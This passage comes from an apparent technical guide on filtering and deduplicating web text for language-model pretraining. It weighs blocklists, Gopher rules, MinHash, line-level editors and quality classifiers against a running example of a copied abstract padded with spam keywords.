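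The punctuation rule also removes headings, lists, tables, poems and code. Dolma, an open corpus from 2024, drops a page if the rule removes more than half of its lines. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) adapts Dolma's filters but uses this rule only to clean pages, because using it to drop them removed many valid texts with ordinary website boilerplate. Another common version sets a minimum share of punctuated lines. Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2025) set it at 12% in *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)*.

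### Lists of bad words

C4 drops any page that contains even one word on its blocklist. At least one of the soil chemistry page's hundred adult keywords is almost certainly on that list, so C4 would normally drop the whole page, including the abstract, unless its line rules had already deleted the keywords.

A single match is weak evidence on a long page, because every extra paragraph is another chance to use a listed word. Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without this rule, so its effect is easy to calculate:

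| | Documents | Tokens | Tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 without the bad-word rule | 395 million | 198 billion | about 500 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | about 430 |
| Removed by the rule | 30 million | 42 billion | about 1,400 |

The rule removed under 8% of the documents but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. Some of them were surely pornographic stories, but Penedo and colleagues warn that such rules easily block medical and legal pages. One listed term is enough to remove a page, and a page about contraception or sexually transmitted infections can hardly avoid naming parts of the body. Dodge and colleagues also found that this rule disproportionately removed text from and about minorities, a harm discussed in a later section.

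*Fietje* (2024) adapted a model to Dutch using a deliberately strict word filter, which dropped every document containing a word on its list. The list includes "zak", an everyday word for a bag, and "pleuritis", an inflammation of the lining of the lungs whose name Dutch speakers also use as a curse. The project plans to refine the list.

Newer pipelines often require more than one match to drop a page. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) drops a page with more than ten matches. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026), which built a German model, drops a text if more than one word in 200 is profane (a ratio of 0.005). The table gives the number of listed words needed to drop a page under each rule.

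| Rule | Soil chemistry page, 400 words | Soil chemistry page, 600 words | Sexual health guide, 5,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4: any listed word | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gold and colleagues: more than 0.5% of words | 3 | 4 | 26 |
| *Essential-Web v1.0*: more than ten | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The ratio is the best of the three for these pages, but it would still drop a short clinical leaflet that uses a listed term three times in 400 words. No threshold helps with words missing from the list, including most gambling terms, deliberate misspellings and slang in other languages.

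DeepMind avoided using word lists to filter Gopher's training data, saying they can remove inoffensive text about minorities. Instead, it used SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit content, which also uses signals from outside the text. Most model developers don't have access to SafeSearch at that scale.

### Gopher's rules for whole pages

*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, names search-engine keywords as one kind of text its rules should remove. Each rule sets a limit for the whole page:

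| What the rule measures | The page fails if | Soil chemistry page with 100 keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | Below 50 or above 100,000 | Passes with 400 |
| Mean word length | Below 3 or above 10 characters | Passes |
| Hash signs or ellipses per word | Above 0.1 for either | Passes unless more than 40 keywords are hashtags |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | Above 90% | Passes unless nearly every line is a bulleted keyword |
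| Lines that end with an ellipsis | Above 30% | Passes |
| Words with at least one letter | Below 80% | Passes |
| Stop words: the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with | Fewer than two of the eight | Passes on the abstract alone |
| Duplicate lines or paragraphs | Above 30% of either, or 20% of characters | Passes unless the spammer repeats lines |
| Most frequent sequence of 2, 3 or 4 words | Above 20%, 18% or 16% of characters | Probably passes |
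| All repeated sequences of 5 to 10 words | Above 15% of characters for 5 words, falling to 10% for 10 words | Probably passes |

The stop-word rule separates prose from keyword lists better than the other rules do. Stop words are very common words that hold sentences together. The keywords alone would probably fail this rule, unless they were phrases like "how to play with the bonus". But a page passes if it contains two stop words anywhere. The abstract's first sentence probably contains two, and if so, the page passes this rule however many keywords it has.

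Most of the other rules use averages and shares, so good prose on a page reduces the effect of the spam. If the words in the abstract average 6 characters, the keywords would need to average more than 22 to raise the page's mean word length above 10.

Added text also dilutes repetition. Suppose the keywords take up 650 characters and include a 12-character phrase, such as "casino bonus", 11 times among other words. On a page of keywords alone, the phrase makes up 20.3% of the text (132 of 650 characters), and the page fails. With a 2,000-character abstract above the keywords, the phrase makes up 5% (132 of 2,650 characters), well within the limit. Weaving, an old spamming technique, achieves the same dilution.

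### What current pipelines have changed

Gopher's original limits are still common. Both *FLUX* and Gowtham and colleagues use them almost unchanged, and *Fine PT-PT Web* applies Gopher's rules with Portuguese stop words. *FineWeb2* (2025) keeps the minimum of two stop words but builds a separate list for each language from words above a set frequency. This took some care because some languages' Wikipedias contain so much English that English words got into the lists.

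Other pipelines have changed the limits. *The German Commons* (2025) requires six stop words instead of two, and an average word length between 4.8 and 7.3 characters. The soil chemistry abstract would meet either stop-word minimum. *Essential-Web v1.0* loosens the repetition limit, allowing repeated five-word sequences to make up 60% of a page's characters, compared with Gopher's 15%.

*FLUX* adds a rule that could make a difference to mixed pages. It requires stop words to make up at least 20% of a page. If the keywords contain none, the abstract has to supply them all:

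- With 100 keywords, the page needs 80 stop words (20% of 400), so the abstract passes if 27% of its words are stop words.
- With 300 keywords, the page needs 120 (20% of 600), so 40% of the abstract's words would have to be stop words.

The share of stop words depends on the list used, but about a third is plausible for scientific prose. If so, the first version passes and the second fails. Unlike a minimum count, a minimum share gets harder to meet as the spammer adds keywords, but it also removes more tables, code and bibliographies.

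Published counts of what each rule removes can mislead because they depend on the steps that ran before it. *FLUX* stops checking a page at the first of Gopher's quality rules that it fails, so the count for a later rule includes only pages that passed the earlier ones. In Gowtham and colleagues' pipeline, the stop-word rule removed only 0.05% of the input tokens, but the program that extracted the text had already used stop words to tell prose from boilerplate. *AboutMe* (2024), which compares filters on a sample of web pages, found that more pages failed the length and repetition rules than the others.

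### Losing science, mathematics and code

Hand-written rules can also remove a large amount of good text. The AI company Reflection tested Gopher's rules for *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes its first openly released model. It applied the rules, with their usual limits, to the science, code and mathematics pages it had chosen for training. The rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in each subject, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total, which is 13% of all the unique text in the model's training data. Reflection considered these pages good, since they had already passed its own filters.

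Gopher's symbol rule counts only hash signs and ellipses, so it would catch code with many comments marked by hashes, but few equations. Other rules probably matter more. At most 20% of the words on a page can lack a letter, and if an equation has spaces around its numbers and operators, each one counts as such a word. Tables and code repeat the same short sequences, which can trigger the repetition rules, and a page of pure code may not contain the stop words that Gopher requires.

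Some rules from other projects remove even more technical text. *mOSCAR* (2024) discards any block of text that contains a curly bracket or more than two comparison signs such as "<". This removes stray web code, but also nearly anything in LaTeX, the notation mathematicians use to write their papers, and most code in languages like C and Java.

### How Reflection searched for better rules

Reflection first sorted its pages by subject. Three small classifiers scored each page for mathematics, code and science, and the page went to the first of these subjects, in that order, whose score exceeded a threshold. The rest went into English and non-English groups. For each subject, the company then had a language model rate a random sample of several thousand documents from 0 to 4. It used the ratings to calculate the efficiency of possible rules:

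efficiency = (mean rating of kept text − mean rating of all text) ÷ share of tokens removed

Long documents count for more in the means. Suppose a rule removes 10% of the tokens, with a mean rating of 1, and keeps 90%, with a mean of 2. The rule raises the mean from 1.9 to 2, and dividing this gain of 0.1 by the fraction removed, also 0.1, gives an efficiency of 1. Efficiency always equals the difference between the mean ratings of the kept and removed text, here 2 − 1, so a rule that removes text at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

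After setting basic limits on document length and mean word length, Reflection repeated four steps:

1. Generate rules with one or two conditions, using many possible thresholds, and calculate their efficiency on the documents still in the sample.
2. Read what the leading rules would remove and keep, then choose one. This was sometimes not the top-ranked rule, and sometimes the threshold needed adjusting.
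3. Apply the rule to the sample.
4. Stop when the remaining rules are no longer efficient enough to justify removing more text.

After deduplication, the resulting rules removed 15% of the remaining science tokens, 18% of the code and 45% of the mathematics, compared with 68% of general English. These figures are not directly comparable with the 80 to 88%, which Reflection measured on its final selection, but they suggest that rules written for a particular subject can remove much less text.

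The method has two weaknesses for mixed pages. Pages like the soil chemistry example may be too rare to appear in a sample of several thousand, in which case the search would not produce a rule for them. The copied abstract would also probably put the page in the science group, where the rules remove the least. *Essential-Web v1.0* has a similar gap. Pages that its classifiers score above 0.3 for mathematics or web code skip several later checks, including the one for listed words, so a page with adult keywords could avoid that check if it also contained a copied mathematics abstract. Neither report tests this, but a simple remedy would be to exempt technical pages from the rules about prose and keep the check for adult terms.

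### What the host and its links add

The rules so far judge each page alone, so they miss cases like the Slovak content farm, whose pages looked clean individually but shared two hosting domains. Filters can also use evidence from other pages on the same host and from links between hosts.

In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study for the Common Crawl Foundation, Ostendorff (2026) ran ten classifiers, six for quality and four for topic, on about 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts. Depending on the classifier, 43 to 62% of the variation in scores was between hosts rather than between pages on the same host. Even a few pages from a host help predict the quality of the rest. The share of good pages in a sample of three had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share among the host's other pages, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none.

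He then simulated a crawler that samples three pages per host and fetches more from the hosts whose samples score highest. Per page fetched, it found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a crawler that treated every host equally, but only 1.7 times as many in larger crawls. The simulations used pages that Common Crawl had already fetched and measured quality only by a classifier's score.

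Links were much less useful. Common Crawl ranks hosts by harmonic centrality, the sum of 1 ÷ distance over all other hosts, where distance is the fewest links needed to reach the host from another. A host with direct links from 10 others and two-step paths from 100 more would score 10 + 50 = 60. In a simulated crawl limited to 10% of the pages, choosing hosts by centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as choosing at random. Choosing with perfect knowledge of each host's quality would have found 4 to 8 times as many. Centrality did poorly partly because central hosts hold both good and bad pages. It also roughly halved the number of top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .sk) in the crawl.

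Links can still help detect spam, which is a narrower problem than quality. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which link patterns helped classify spam better than text alone. An older method, TrustRank, starts from sites that people have checked and passes trust along their links, on the assumption that good sites rarely link to spam.

That theory fails for a hijacked subdomain, because its new owner inherits the old project's links and any trust they carry. Reputation also tends to change slowly. Ostendorff found that hosts' centrality ranks correlated at about 0.85 or higher with their ranks up to 15 months later. That stability let him use one link graph for several crawls, but it suggests a hijacked host could keep its good rank long after the takeover.

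Sampling pages from the host might not help either. Three pages from the soil chemistry subdomain would contain three copied abstracts, and a classifier that scores academic prose highly could select the rest for crawling. The share of a host's pages that contain listed words, which the Japanese blocklist uses, looks like a safer signal. So does a sudden change in a host's content between crawls, which is how researchers found thousands of hijacks. Ostendorff did not test any of these signals on hijacked hosts.

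### Choices for a builder and signs of failure

Total page counts will not reveal most of these errors. A builder who stores a sample of removed pages, along with the rule that removed each one, can check for both kinds:

| Choice | Sign of removing too much | Sign of removing too little |
|---|---|---|
| Block single hosts or whole domains | A university or blogging platform has no pages left | Some academic hosts have listed words on most of their pages |
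| Strict or loose language threshold | Removed pages contain many formulas or much code | Kept pages contain long passages in another language |
| Drop a page for one listed word, a fixed number or a share | Removed pages are much longer than kept ones, or many are medical | Listed words cluster in one part of a kept page |
| Require a minimum number or share of stop words | Tables and bibliographies disappear | Kept pages begin as prose and end with no stop words |
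| Use the same rules for every subject or separate ones | Mathematics and code shrink far more than general text | Adult or gambling terms appear in the science group |
| Favour hosts with good reputations | Small languages and little-known sites lose most of their pages | A well-linked host suddenly gains thousands of pages on a new subject |

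## Handling copied academic pages: finding duplicates and cutting out spam

The filters described so far mostly judge a page by its own text or address, while duplicate removal compares pages with each other. Duplicate removal often misses a spammer's copy of an abstract that also exists in a clean version, because the added spam makes the two pages look different. When the pages do match, the builder may keep the copy with the spam. Line-level cleaning, which deletes the spam and keeps the prose, could solve both problems, but it sometimes deletes good text too.

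### Exact and near-duplicates

The method that takes the least computing power finds only identical texts. A program turns each document into a hash, a short number calculated from its characters, and discards any document whose hash it has already seen. Changing a single character almost always changes the hash, so one added keyword is enough to hide a copy.

To find near-duplicates, dataset builders usually break each document into overlapping five-word sequences (words 1 to 5, words 2 to 6 and so on). The Jaccard similarity of two documents is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either. It is 1 for identical texts and 0 for texts with no sequence in common.

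Comparing every pair of pages in a crawl would take far too long, so builders use MinHash, a shortcut that Andrei Broder published in 1997. A hash function gives every sequence an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each document. Every sequence in either of two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the documents' minimums match exactly when that sequence is in both. The probability of a match is therefore *s*, the share of all their distinct sequences that the two documents have in common.

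The program repeats this with many hash functions and sorts the results into *b* buckets of *r* numbers each. Two documents match if all the numbers in at least one bucket agree:

- All *r* numbers in a given bucket agree with probability *s*^*r*.
- That bucket fails with probability 1 − *s*^*r*.
- All *b* buckets fail with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.
- At least one bucket agrees with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

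*The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses 112 hash functions, split into 14 buckets of 8. With these settings, two documents with a similarity of .70 have a 56% chance of matching, rising to 92% at .80 and 98.8% at .85. *FineWeb2* uses the same settings.

### How spam hides a copied abstract

The soil chemistry abstract has 300 words and therefore 296 sequences. With 100 keywords added, the page has 400 words and 396 sequences. If no sequence occurs twice, the similarity between this page and a clean copy of the abstract is

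296 ÷ 396 ≈ .75,

and FineWeb's settings would match them about 76% of the time. With 300 keywords, the similarity is 296 ÷ 596, or about .50, and the probability of a match falls to about 5%.

RefinedWeb used 450 buckets of 20 hashes, which takes far more computation and gives a sharper cut-off. The table compares the two settings at the same similarities.

| Keywords added to the abstract | Similarity to a clean copy | Match with FineWeb's settings | Match with RefinedWeb's settings |
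|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .86 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | .75 | 76% | 74% |
| 200 | .60 | 20% | 1.5% |
| 300 | .50 | 5% | 0.04% |

The sharper cut-off makes no real difference at 100 keywords and makes long keyword lists even better at hiding a copy.

Spam pages can also fail to match each other. If two pages have the same abstract but 100 different keywords each, their similarity is 296 ÷ 496, or about 0.6, and FineWeb's settings match them only 20% of the time. With 300 different keywords each, they match about 0.2% of the time. A spammer who varies the keywords could get the same abstract into a corpus many times. Almost every page of the Slovak content farm was also the only page in its duplicate group.

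Some pipelines check each match again, which reduces false matches but lets more spam-wrapped copies through. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a pipeline that uses 14 buckets of 8 on sequences of five characters, then requires an estimated similarity of at least .8. A pair at .75 would usually fail. Reflection added an edit-distance check, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. Edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, so each added keyword increases it.

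Containment, the share of one document's sequences that also occur in another, is a better measure for this problem. Broder's 1997 paper covers it alongside similarity. All 296 of the abstract's sequences occur in the spam page, so the containment is 1 no matter how many keywords follow. Finding the pairs to compare is difficult, though, because MinHash buckets pick out pairs by their overall similarity. A builder with a trusted collection of abstracts could instead index the abstracts' five-word sequences and search the crawl for them.

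### Which copy survives

FineWeb keeps one document at random from each group of duplicates. If an abstract appears on one clean page and one spam page with 100 keywords, the two are grouped as duplicates 76% of the time. There is therefore a 38% chance that only the clean copy survives, a 38% chance that only the spam page does, and a 24% chance that both stay. More clean copies in the group make the spam page less likely to survive, and with nine, its chance is one in ten.

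The order of deduplication and filtering also affects which abstracts survive. The FineWeb2 pipeline removed duplicates before applying its quality filters. If a pipeline in that order keeps a spam page's copy of an abstract instead of a clean one, and a filter then drops the spam page for its keywords, the corpus loses the abstract. Filtering first avoids this whenever the filter recognises the spam page.

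When only the spam-wrapped copy survives, the corpus can also lose the record of where and when the text was published. *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) says its pipeline stores each document's web address, crawl time, language and hash as metadata. For a spam page, the address would be the hijacked subdomain, and the crawl time may be years after publication. The journal's name and the publication date often appear outside the abstract, so the spammer may not have copied them.

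Corrections and retractions are a more serious loss. A journal can put a notice on its own page, but the withdrawn result will still appear sound in the spammer's copy. Requests not to use text for training can be lost in the same way, because publishers usually put them in a site-wide file or a page's HTML rather than in the prose. A builder who honours such a request could exclude the journal's page but train on the spammer's copy. How often this happens is unknown.

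A builder can reduce these losses by ranking the copies instead of choosing one at random. Reflection's pipeline uses document rank when deciding what to remove. For academic text, a sensible ranking would put the publisher or a recognised archive first, followed by the copy with the least surrounding material. The builder should also keep the URLs of the discarded copies, since one of them may be the original. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes software that can keep every duplicate and label it with its group and the group's size.

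### Removing duplicates within each crawl or across all of them

Penedo and colleagues at first removed near-duplicates across all 96 crawls in FineWeb. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting from each older crawl anything that matched a document they had already kept. This reduced about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion and removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls. A model trained on 350 billion of the remaining tokens was hardly better than one trained without duplicate removal and scored well below a model trained on RefinedWeb.

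To find out why, the researchers took a crawl from late 2013 and trained one model on the roughly 31 billion tokens they had kept. They trained another on the removed text, which they first cut from about 460 billion tokens to 171 billion by removing duplicates within that crawl alone. The model trained on the removed text did better. When the researchers read samples, they found more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and badly formatted text in the kept text than in the removed text.

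Removing duplicates across crawls can increase the share of spam in a corpus. Suppose ten crawls each contain the same nine good pages and one new spam page. Removing duplicates within each crawl changes nothing, so 10 of the 100 pages are spam. Removing them across all ten crawls leaves 9 good pages and 10 spam pages, so more than half the corpus is spam. This can happen in practice because good pages often stay online for years and appear in many crawls, while spam that changes its wording looks new each time.

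Removing duplicates within each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens, and a model trained on a sample of them performed as well as one trained on RefinedWeb. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from thinning out groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that thinning out groups of fewer than about 100 can harm the model. They then tried lighter methods across all crawls, including keeping one document per web address and one copy of each line. These methods removed between 71.5% and 85% of the remaining tokens, and all of them made the models worse.

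The experiment measures only part of the harm from repetition, because a random sample contains fewer repeats than the corpus it comes from. In the team's simulation, every document occurred 100 times in a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, yet nearly all documents in a sample of 1 billion tokens were unique. A model trained on most of the corpus would get many more repeats than the test models did.

Later projects have tried to compromise between removing duplicates and keeping them. FineWeb2's builders remove duplicates across all crawls in each language but record how many copies each document had, then repeat some documents in training based on that count. This method, which they call rehydration, helped even in languages where removing duplicates alone did little. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes similar weights, with a cap for very large groups of duplicates because these tend to be spam or boilerplate.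 xGen-small's developers keep several versions from each group so that a repeated document can appear in different wordings.

A cap on large groups of duplicates would catch spam pages that are exact copies of each other, but it would miss the soil chemistry page if each version has different keywords, because most versions would be in a group of their own.

### What repeated copies do to a model

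The best-supported effect of repetition is memorisation, where a model can reproduce a passage word for word. *Merlin* (2026) summarises the main earlier results. Removing repeated passages cut memorisation about tenfold. Memorisation rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 adds about as much as going from 1 to 10. Near-copies count for about 80% as much as exact ones.

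Surrounding spam probably gives even less protection than that last figure suggests, since it leaves the abstract's own wording intact. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) gives some indirect support. It describes further training of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Eight-token sequences from passages the model memorised occurred much more often elsewhere in the new training data than sequences from passages it did not memorise, so scattered partial copies seem to have a cumulative effect. Pretraining may differ from this later training.

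Repetition also helps models learn facts, at least up to a point. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites earlier work in which models did better on knowledge tests about people and things that appeared more often in the training data, but notes that too much repetition can make a model worse overall. In an experiment in *Memorization Sinks* (2025), repeating documents from a rare kind of text, simple children's stories, improved the model's predictions on new stories of that kind, but the model also memorised the repeated ones.

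Pages that repeat a rarely mentioned finding may be worth keeping, particularly if their wording differs. Identical copies of one abstract are less useful because they increase memorisation without showing the model another way to express the finding.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier controlled study in which repeating a small part of the training data worsened predictions on new text, though the damage did not rise steadily with the number of repeats. It also criticises the study for training every model on 300 billion tokens, which gave the small models too much training and the large ones too little.

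### Removing repeated passages inside documents

Comparing whole documents misses text that two otherwise different pages share. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, first removed near-duplicate documents from FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, which cut it from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion. When they split the remaining text into lines, only 54.2% of it was in lines that occurred once, and 11.1% was in lines that occurred more than 20 times. The most repeated passages were mainly templates, menus, copyright notices and advertisements. Passages with only a few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposts.

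Their method therefore keeps more copies of rare, short passages. It splits documents at line breaks and sentence ends and counts how often each piece occurs across the corpus. For a piece that occurs *C* times and is *L* characters long, it calculates

*g* = *C* × .97^(*C* − 1)

copies to keep = 1 + (*g* − 1) × (1 − *L* ÷ 512), rounded up.

The method keeps one copy of any repeated piece of text that is 512 characters or longer. To avoid leaving many small gaps in documents, it deletes text only in continuous runs of at least 100 characters.

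If a 150-character sentence from the soil chemistry abstract occurs on ten pages, *g* is about 7.6 and the method keeps six copies. If the spammer uses the same 650-character keyword list on thousands of pages, the method keeps one copy and deletes the rest. This is close to ideal, but it works only if the spammer repeats the list exactly and puts it on its own line. If the spammer shuffled the keywords on each page, the method would keep every version.

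The method chooses which copy to keep by document number, so it might delete a sentence from the journal's page and keep it on the spammer's. It also replaces numbers with a placeholder before comparing text, so "the soil had a pH of 5.2" and "the soil had a pH of 6.8" would count as the same sentence. This works well for page numbers and prices but could delete scientific results.

The team trained a model on about 295 billion tokens of each version and tested it on eight benchmarks. Two of these, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, mainly test factual knowledge.

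| What the team removed from FineWeb-Edu | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Average of eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.87 | 78.75 | 51.89 |
| Duplicate documents | 27.65 | 77.92 | 51.51 |
| Duplicate documents, then all but one copy of each passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 52.14 |
| Duplicate documents, then passages by the formula | 28.14 | 78.89 | 52.90 |

Keeping one copy of each passage gave the lowest scores on both factual tests, which fits the idea that a few repeats help a model learn facts. But the differences are small, and Wang and colleagues report one training run for each version. An older method finds repeated text of any length but compares only documents in the same part of the corpus. It averaged 52.79, so the formula's advantage over it could easily be chance.

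### Cutting out spam line by line

Line-level cleaning finds and deletes text that doesn't belong on a page, without needing a second copy for comparison. Hand-written rules, such as C4's, do this crudely, and since 2024 several teams have trained small language models to do it instead.

*Programming Every Example* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProX, which first decides whether to drop each document and then edits the ones it keeps. A large model writes editing commands for sample documents, such as "remove lines 0 to 5" or "replace this string with nothing". A small model learns from these samples to write commands for the whole corpus, and an ordinary program carries them out. Because the small model outputs only commands, this is much faster than having a model rewrite every page, an approach covered in the next section.

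Zhou and colleagues trained models on about 26 billion tokens of each version of a corpus and averaged their scores on ten benchmarks. The average was 42.1 with the original data, 43.5 after dropping documents, and 44.6 after also editing the remaining ones. The best set of hand-written rules reached 42.8. The small models' edits agreed only moderately with the large model's, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 75 to 77% depending on the small model's size. The reported failure rates were 0.04% for the first stage and 0.36% for the second, but these count only commands that broke or made no sense, not commands that deleted good paragraphs.

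In one of its examples, a university staff page, ProX kept the description of the researcher's work but deleted the lines with the job title and contact details, along with part of a link to the publication list. In another, a bibliography, it tried to delete the web address that identifies a cited paper but got the address wrong, so nothing was deleted. Removing such details may make the prose cleaner, but it also removes evidence of where the text came from.

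Henriksson and colleagues trained a classifier on their labelled FineWeb lines and used it to score every line in a sample of 10 billion tokens. In tests, it recognised 91% of the clean lines, and 12% of the lines it classified as clean were not. It gave one of its lowest scores to a line of photograph tags, so it would probably also give a low score to a line of adult keywords. But the labels also treat bibliographic references as low quality, and the classifier identified these more reliably than any other kind of unwanted line. Filtering a scholarly page with it would tend to delete the references along with the spam.

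One study removed either 8% or 25% of its data and trained small models five times on each version. Models trained on either cleaned version matched the original's best score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, with about a third less training. However, all the models were weak. Those trained on cleaned data finished at about .31, compared with .25 for guessing. The study also didn't compare its cleaning with deleting lines at random.

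### Newer editors and their mistakes

Later work has tried to make the edits more reliable. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RefineX*, had a large model rewrite documents, compared each result with the original, and kept only the deletions as training examples for a small model. A system that can only delete cannot add words that weren't in the original. In their tests, complete rewriting introduced between 5.5 and 19.3 new words per 1,000 tokens, even when the model was told only to delete.

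They also had another model rate documents from 1 to 5 before and after cleaning:

| Rating before cleaning | RefineX: better | RefineX: worse | ProX: better | ProX: worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.2% | 0.66% | 17.2% | 0.96% |
| 3 | 41.2% | 4.58% | 21.5% | 5.47% |
| 4 | 12.7% | 4.86% | 8.3% | 5.64% |

RefineX improved about 64 poor documents for every one it made worse, but fewer than 3 good documents for every one it made worse. Clean academic pages would probably count as good documents, so running an editor over a whole collection of papers to catch a few wrapped in spam could do more harm than good.

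UltraX, the newest of these systems, can also insert text. In *UltraX*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared it with ProX's editing stage by training models with about a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens from each of five corpora. UltraX had the highest average score on all five. On FineWeb it scored 46.14, while ProX scored 45.05, about the same as the original text (45.08). On AICC, a noisier corpus, ProX deleted about a quarter of the documents entirely, and UltraX deleted about an eighth.

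Another experiment on FineWeb edited only part of the data. Editing the worst 78.5% raised the score from 45.08 to 45.59. Editing only the best 21.5% raised it to 45.36, but a version of UltraX without instructions to preserve good content lowered it to 44.77. These are single, small-scale runs in English only, but like the RefineX ratings, they suggest that good pages should be edited lightly.

UltraX inserts text in well under 1% of FineWeb documents. Turning insertion off for scholarly text would still be wise, because an added line might look like something the author wrote.

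None of these teams tested abstracts followed by keyword lists. The soil chemistry page should be easy to clean if the keywords are on their own lines, since they look nothing like the abstract. UltraX also made 45% of its line deletions on FineWeb near the end of the document, which is where these keywords appear. If the keywords continue the abstract's last line, the editor would have to delete only part of that line. Advertising inside sentences, like the essay-mill links on university pages, would be much harder to remove cleanly.

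### When to drop, replace or trim a page

Trimming also makes duplicates easier to find. If an editor removes all 300 keywords, the page becomes identical to the clean abstract, and even exact matching will find it. Removing only 250 raises the similarity from .50 to .86 and the probability of a match from 5% to 99%. Looking for duplicates again after cleaning therefore makes sense, although none of these teams tested this.

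A builder who suspects that a page mixes spam with copied scholarly text could decide as follows:

- **Replace it** if a clean copy exists. The publisher's version is safer than any edited one and comes with its source and date. Containment is the best way to look for it.
- **Trim it** if there is no clean copy and the spam forms a separate block. The builder should mark the source as unknown and check that the remaining text starts and ends where it should.
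- **Drop it** if spam runs through the sentences, if the text may have been altered, or if the original has been retracted or its publisher has asked that it not be used for training.

Dropping an English page is also reasonable when deciding whether to trim it would take much effort, since one abstract adds very little to a corpus of trillions of tokens. The case for trimming out the spam and keeping the abstract is stronger in languages with little scholarly text online, where the spammer's copy is more likely to be the only one in the crawl.

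## Scoring pages with trained classifiers

A quality classifier learns from examples which words and phrases are more common in good text, then gives each page a single score instead of checking features one at a time. FineWeb-Edu, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, three widely used English corpora, all rely on such classifiers. A classifier can remove junk that no rule describes, but its score usually covers the whole page, so a page with a well-written abstract can score well despite the spam keywords below it.

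### Choosing examples and a threshold

*DataComp-LM* (2024) gives a detailed public account of how to build a classifier that scores pages. It introduces DCLM, a benchmark in which researchers filter the same Common Crawl text in different ways, train identical models on the results and compare them. The project filters its own corpus with fastText, a simple and fast text classifier.

The team trained the classifier on 400,000 documents, half labelled good and half bad. The bad ones were a random sample of web pages that had already passed RefinedWeb's hand-written rules, so they were mostly ordinary pages and probably included few keyword lists. The good ones came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The team paired each forum question with its highest-voted answer and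 skipped threads with little activity. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), which still treats this classifier as a current method, notes that the good examples are mostly questions and answers, not encyclopedic prose.

The trained classifier gave each page a probability of belonging to the good group, and the team kept the top 10%. To test these choices, the team trained models with 7 billion parameters and averaged each model's scores across 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

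| Good examples | Share of pages kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 10% | 34.7 |

The choice of good examples mattered more than the threshold. The team could not measure how much such scores vary by chance between training runs, so the smaller differences are less certain.

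Methods that need more computation did no better than fastText. In a comparison of models with 1 billion parameters, the model trained on data filtered with fastText scored 30.2, and the one trained on the same data without the filter scored 27.5. Asking a language model whether each page was useful gave 28.6, and keeping the pages with the best link-based reputation gave 26.1, worse than no filter. *MiniCPM4* (2025) also uses fastText, because classifiers based on language models need much more computation to run. The examples of good text used to train its classifier are more varied, and include textbook-style text and pages that a language model rated highly.

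### Grades from a language model

FineWeb-Edu filters pages with a small model trained to predict the grades a much larger one would give. The larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Pages usually need a predicted grade of at least 3 to stay in the dataset. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes the small model as having 110 million parameters and a limit of 512 tokens.

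That limit affects the invented soil chemistry page. A 300-word scientific abstract takes up roughly 400 tokens, which leaves room for about 100 tokens of keywords. If the builder cuts off longer pages, the version with 300 keywords gets the same grade as the version with 100, because the classifier never scores the part that differs.

Nvidia used the same kind of classifier to score pages for its Nemotron-CC corpus. Two of its classifiers use the same small model as FineWeb-Edu's but were trained on grades from different language models. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes two classifiers, DCLM's and another fastText classifier trained partly on pages that a language model had marked as educational.

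A corpus builder who has several scores for each page needs a rule for combining them. Keeping every page with at least one high score preserves more kinds of good text, but it also makes it easier for pages that mix good and bad text to get in. Requiring every score to be high removes more of the unusual good pages, because one low score is enough to reject a page.

### Perplexity and word frequency

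Two other methods need no examples of bad text. One uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a page. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Builders can discard pages whose perplexity is unusually high or low.

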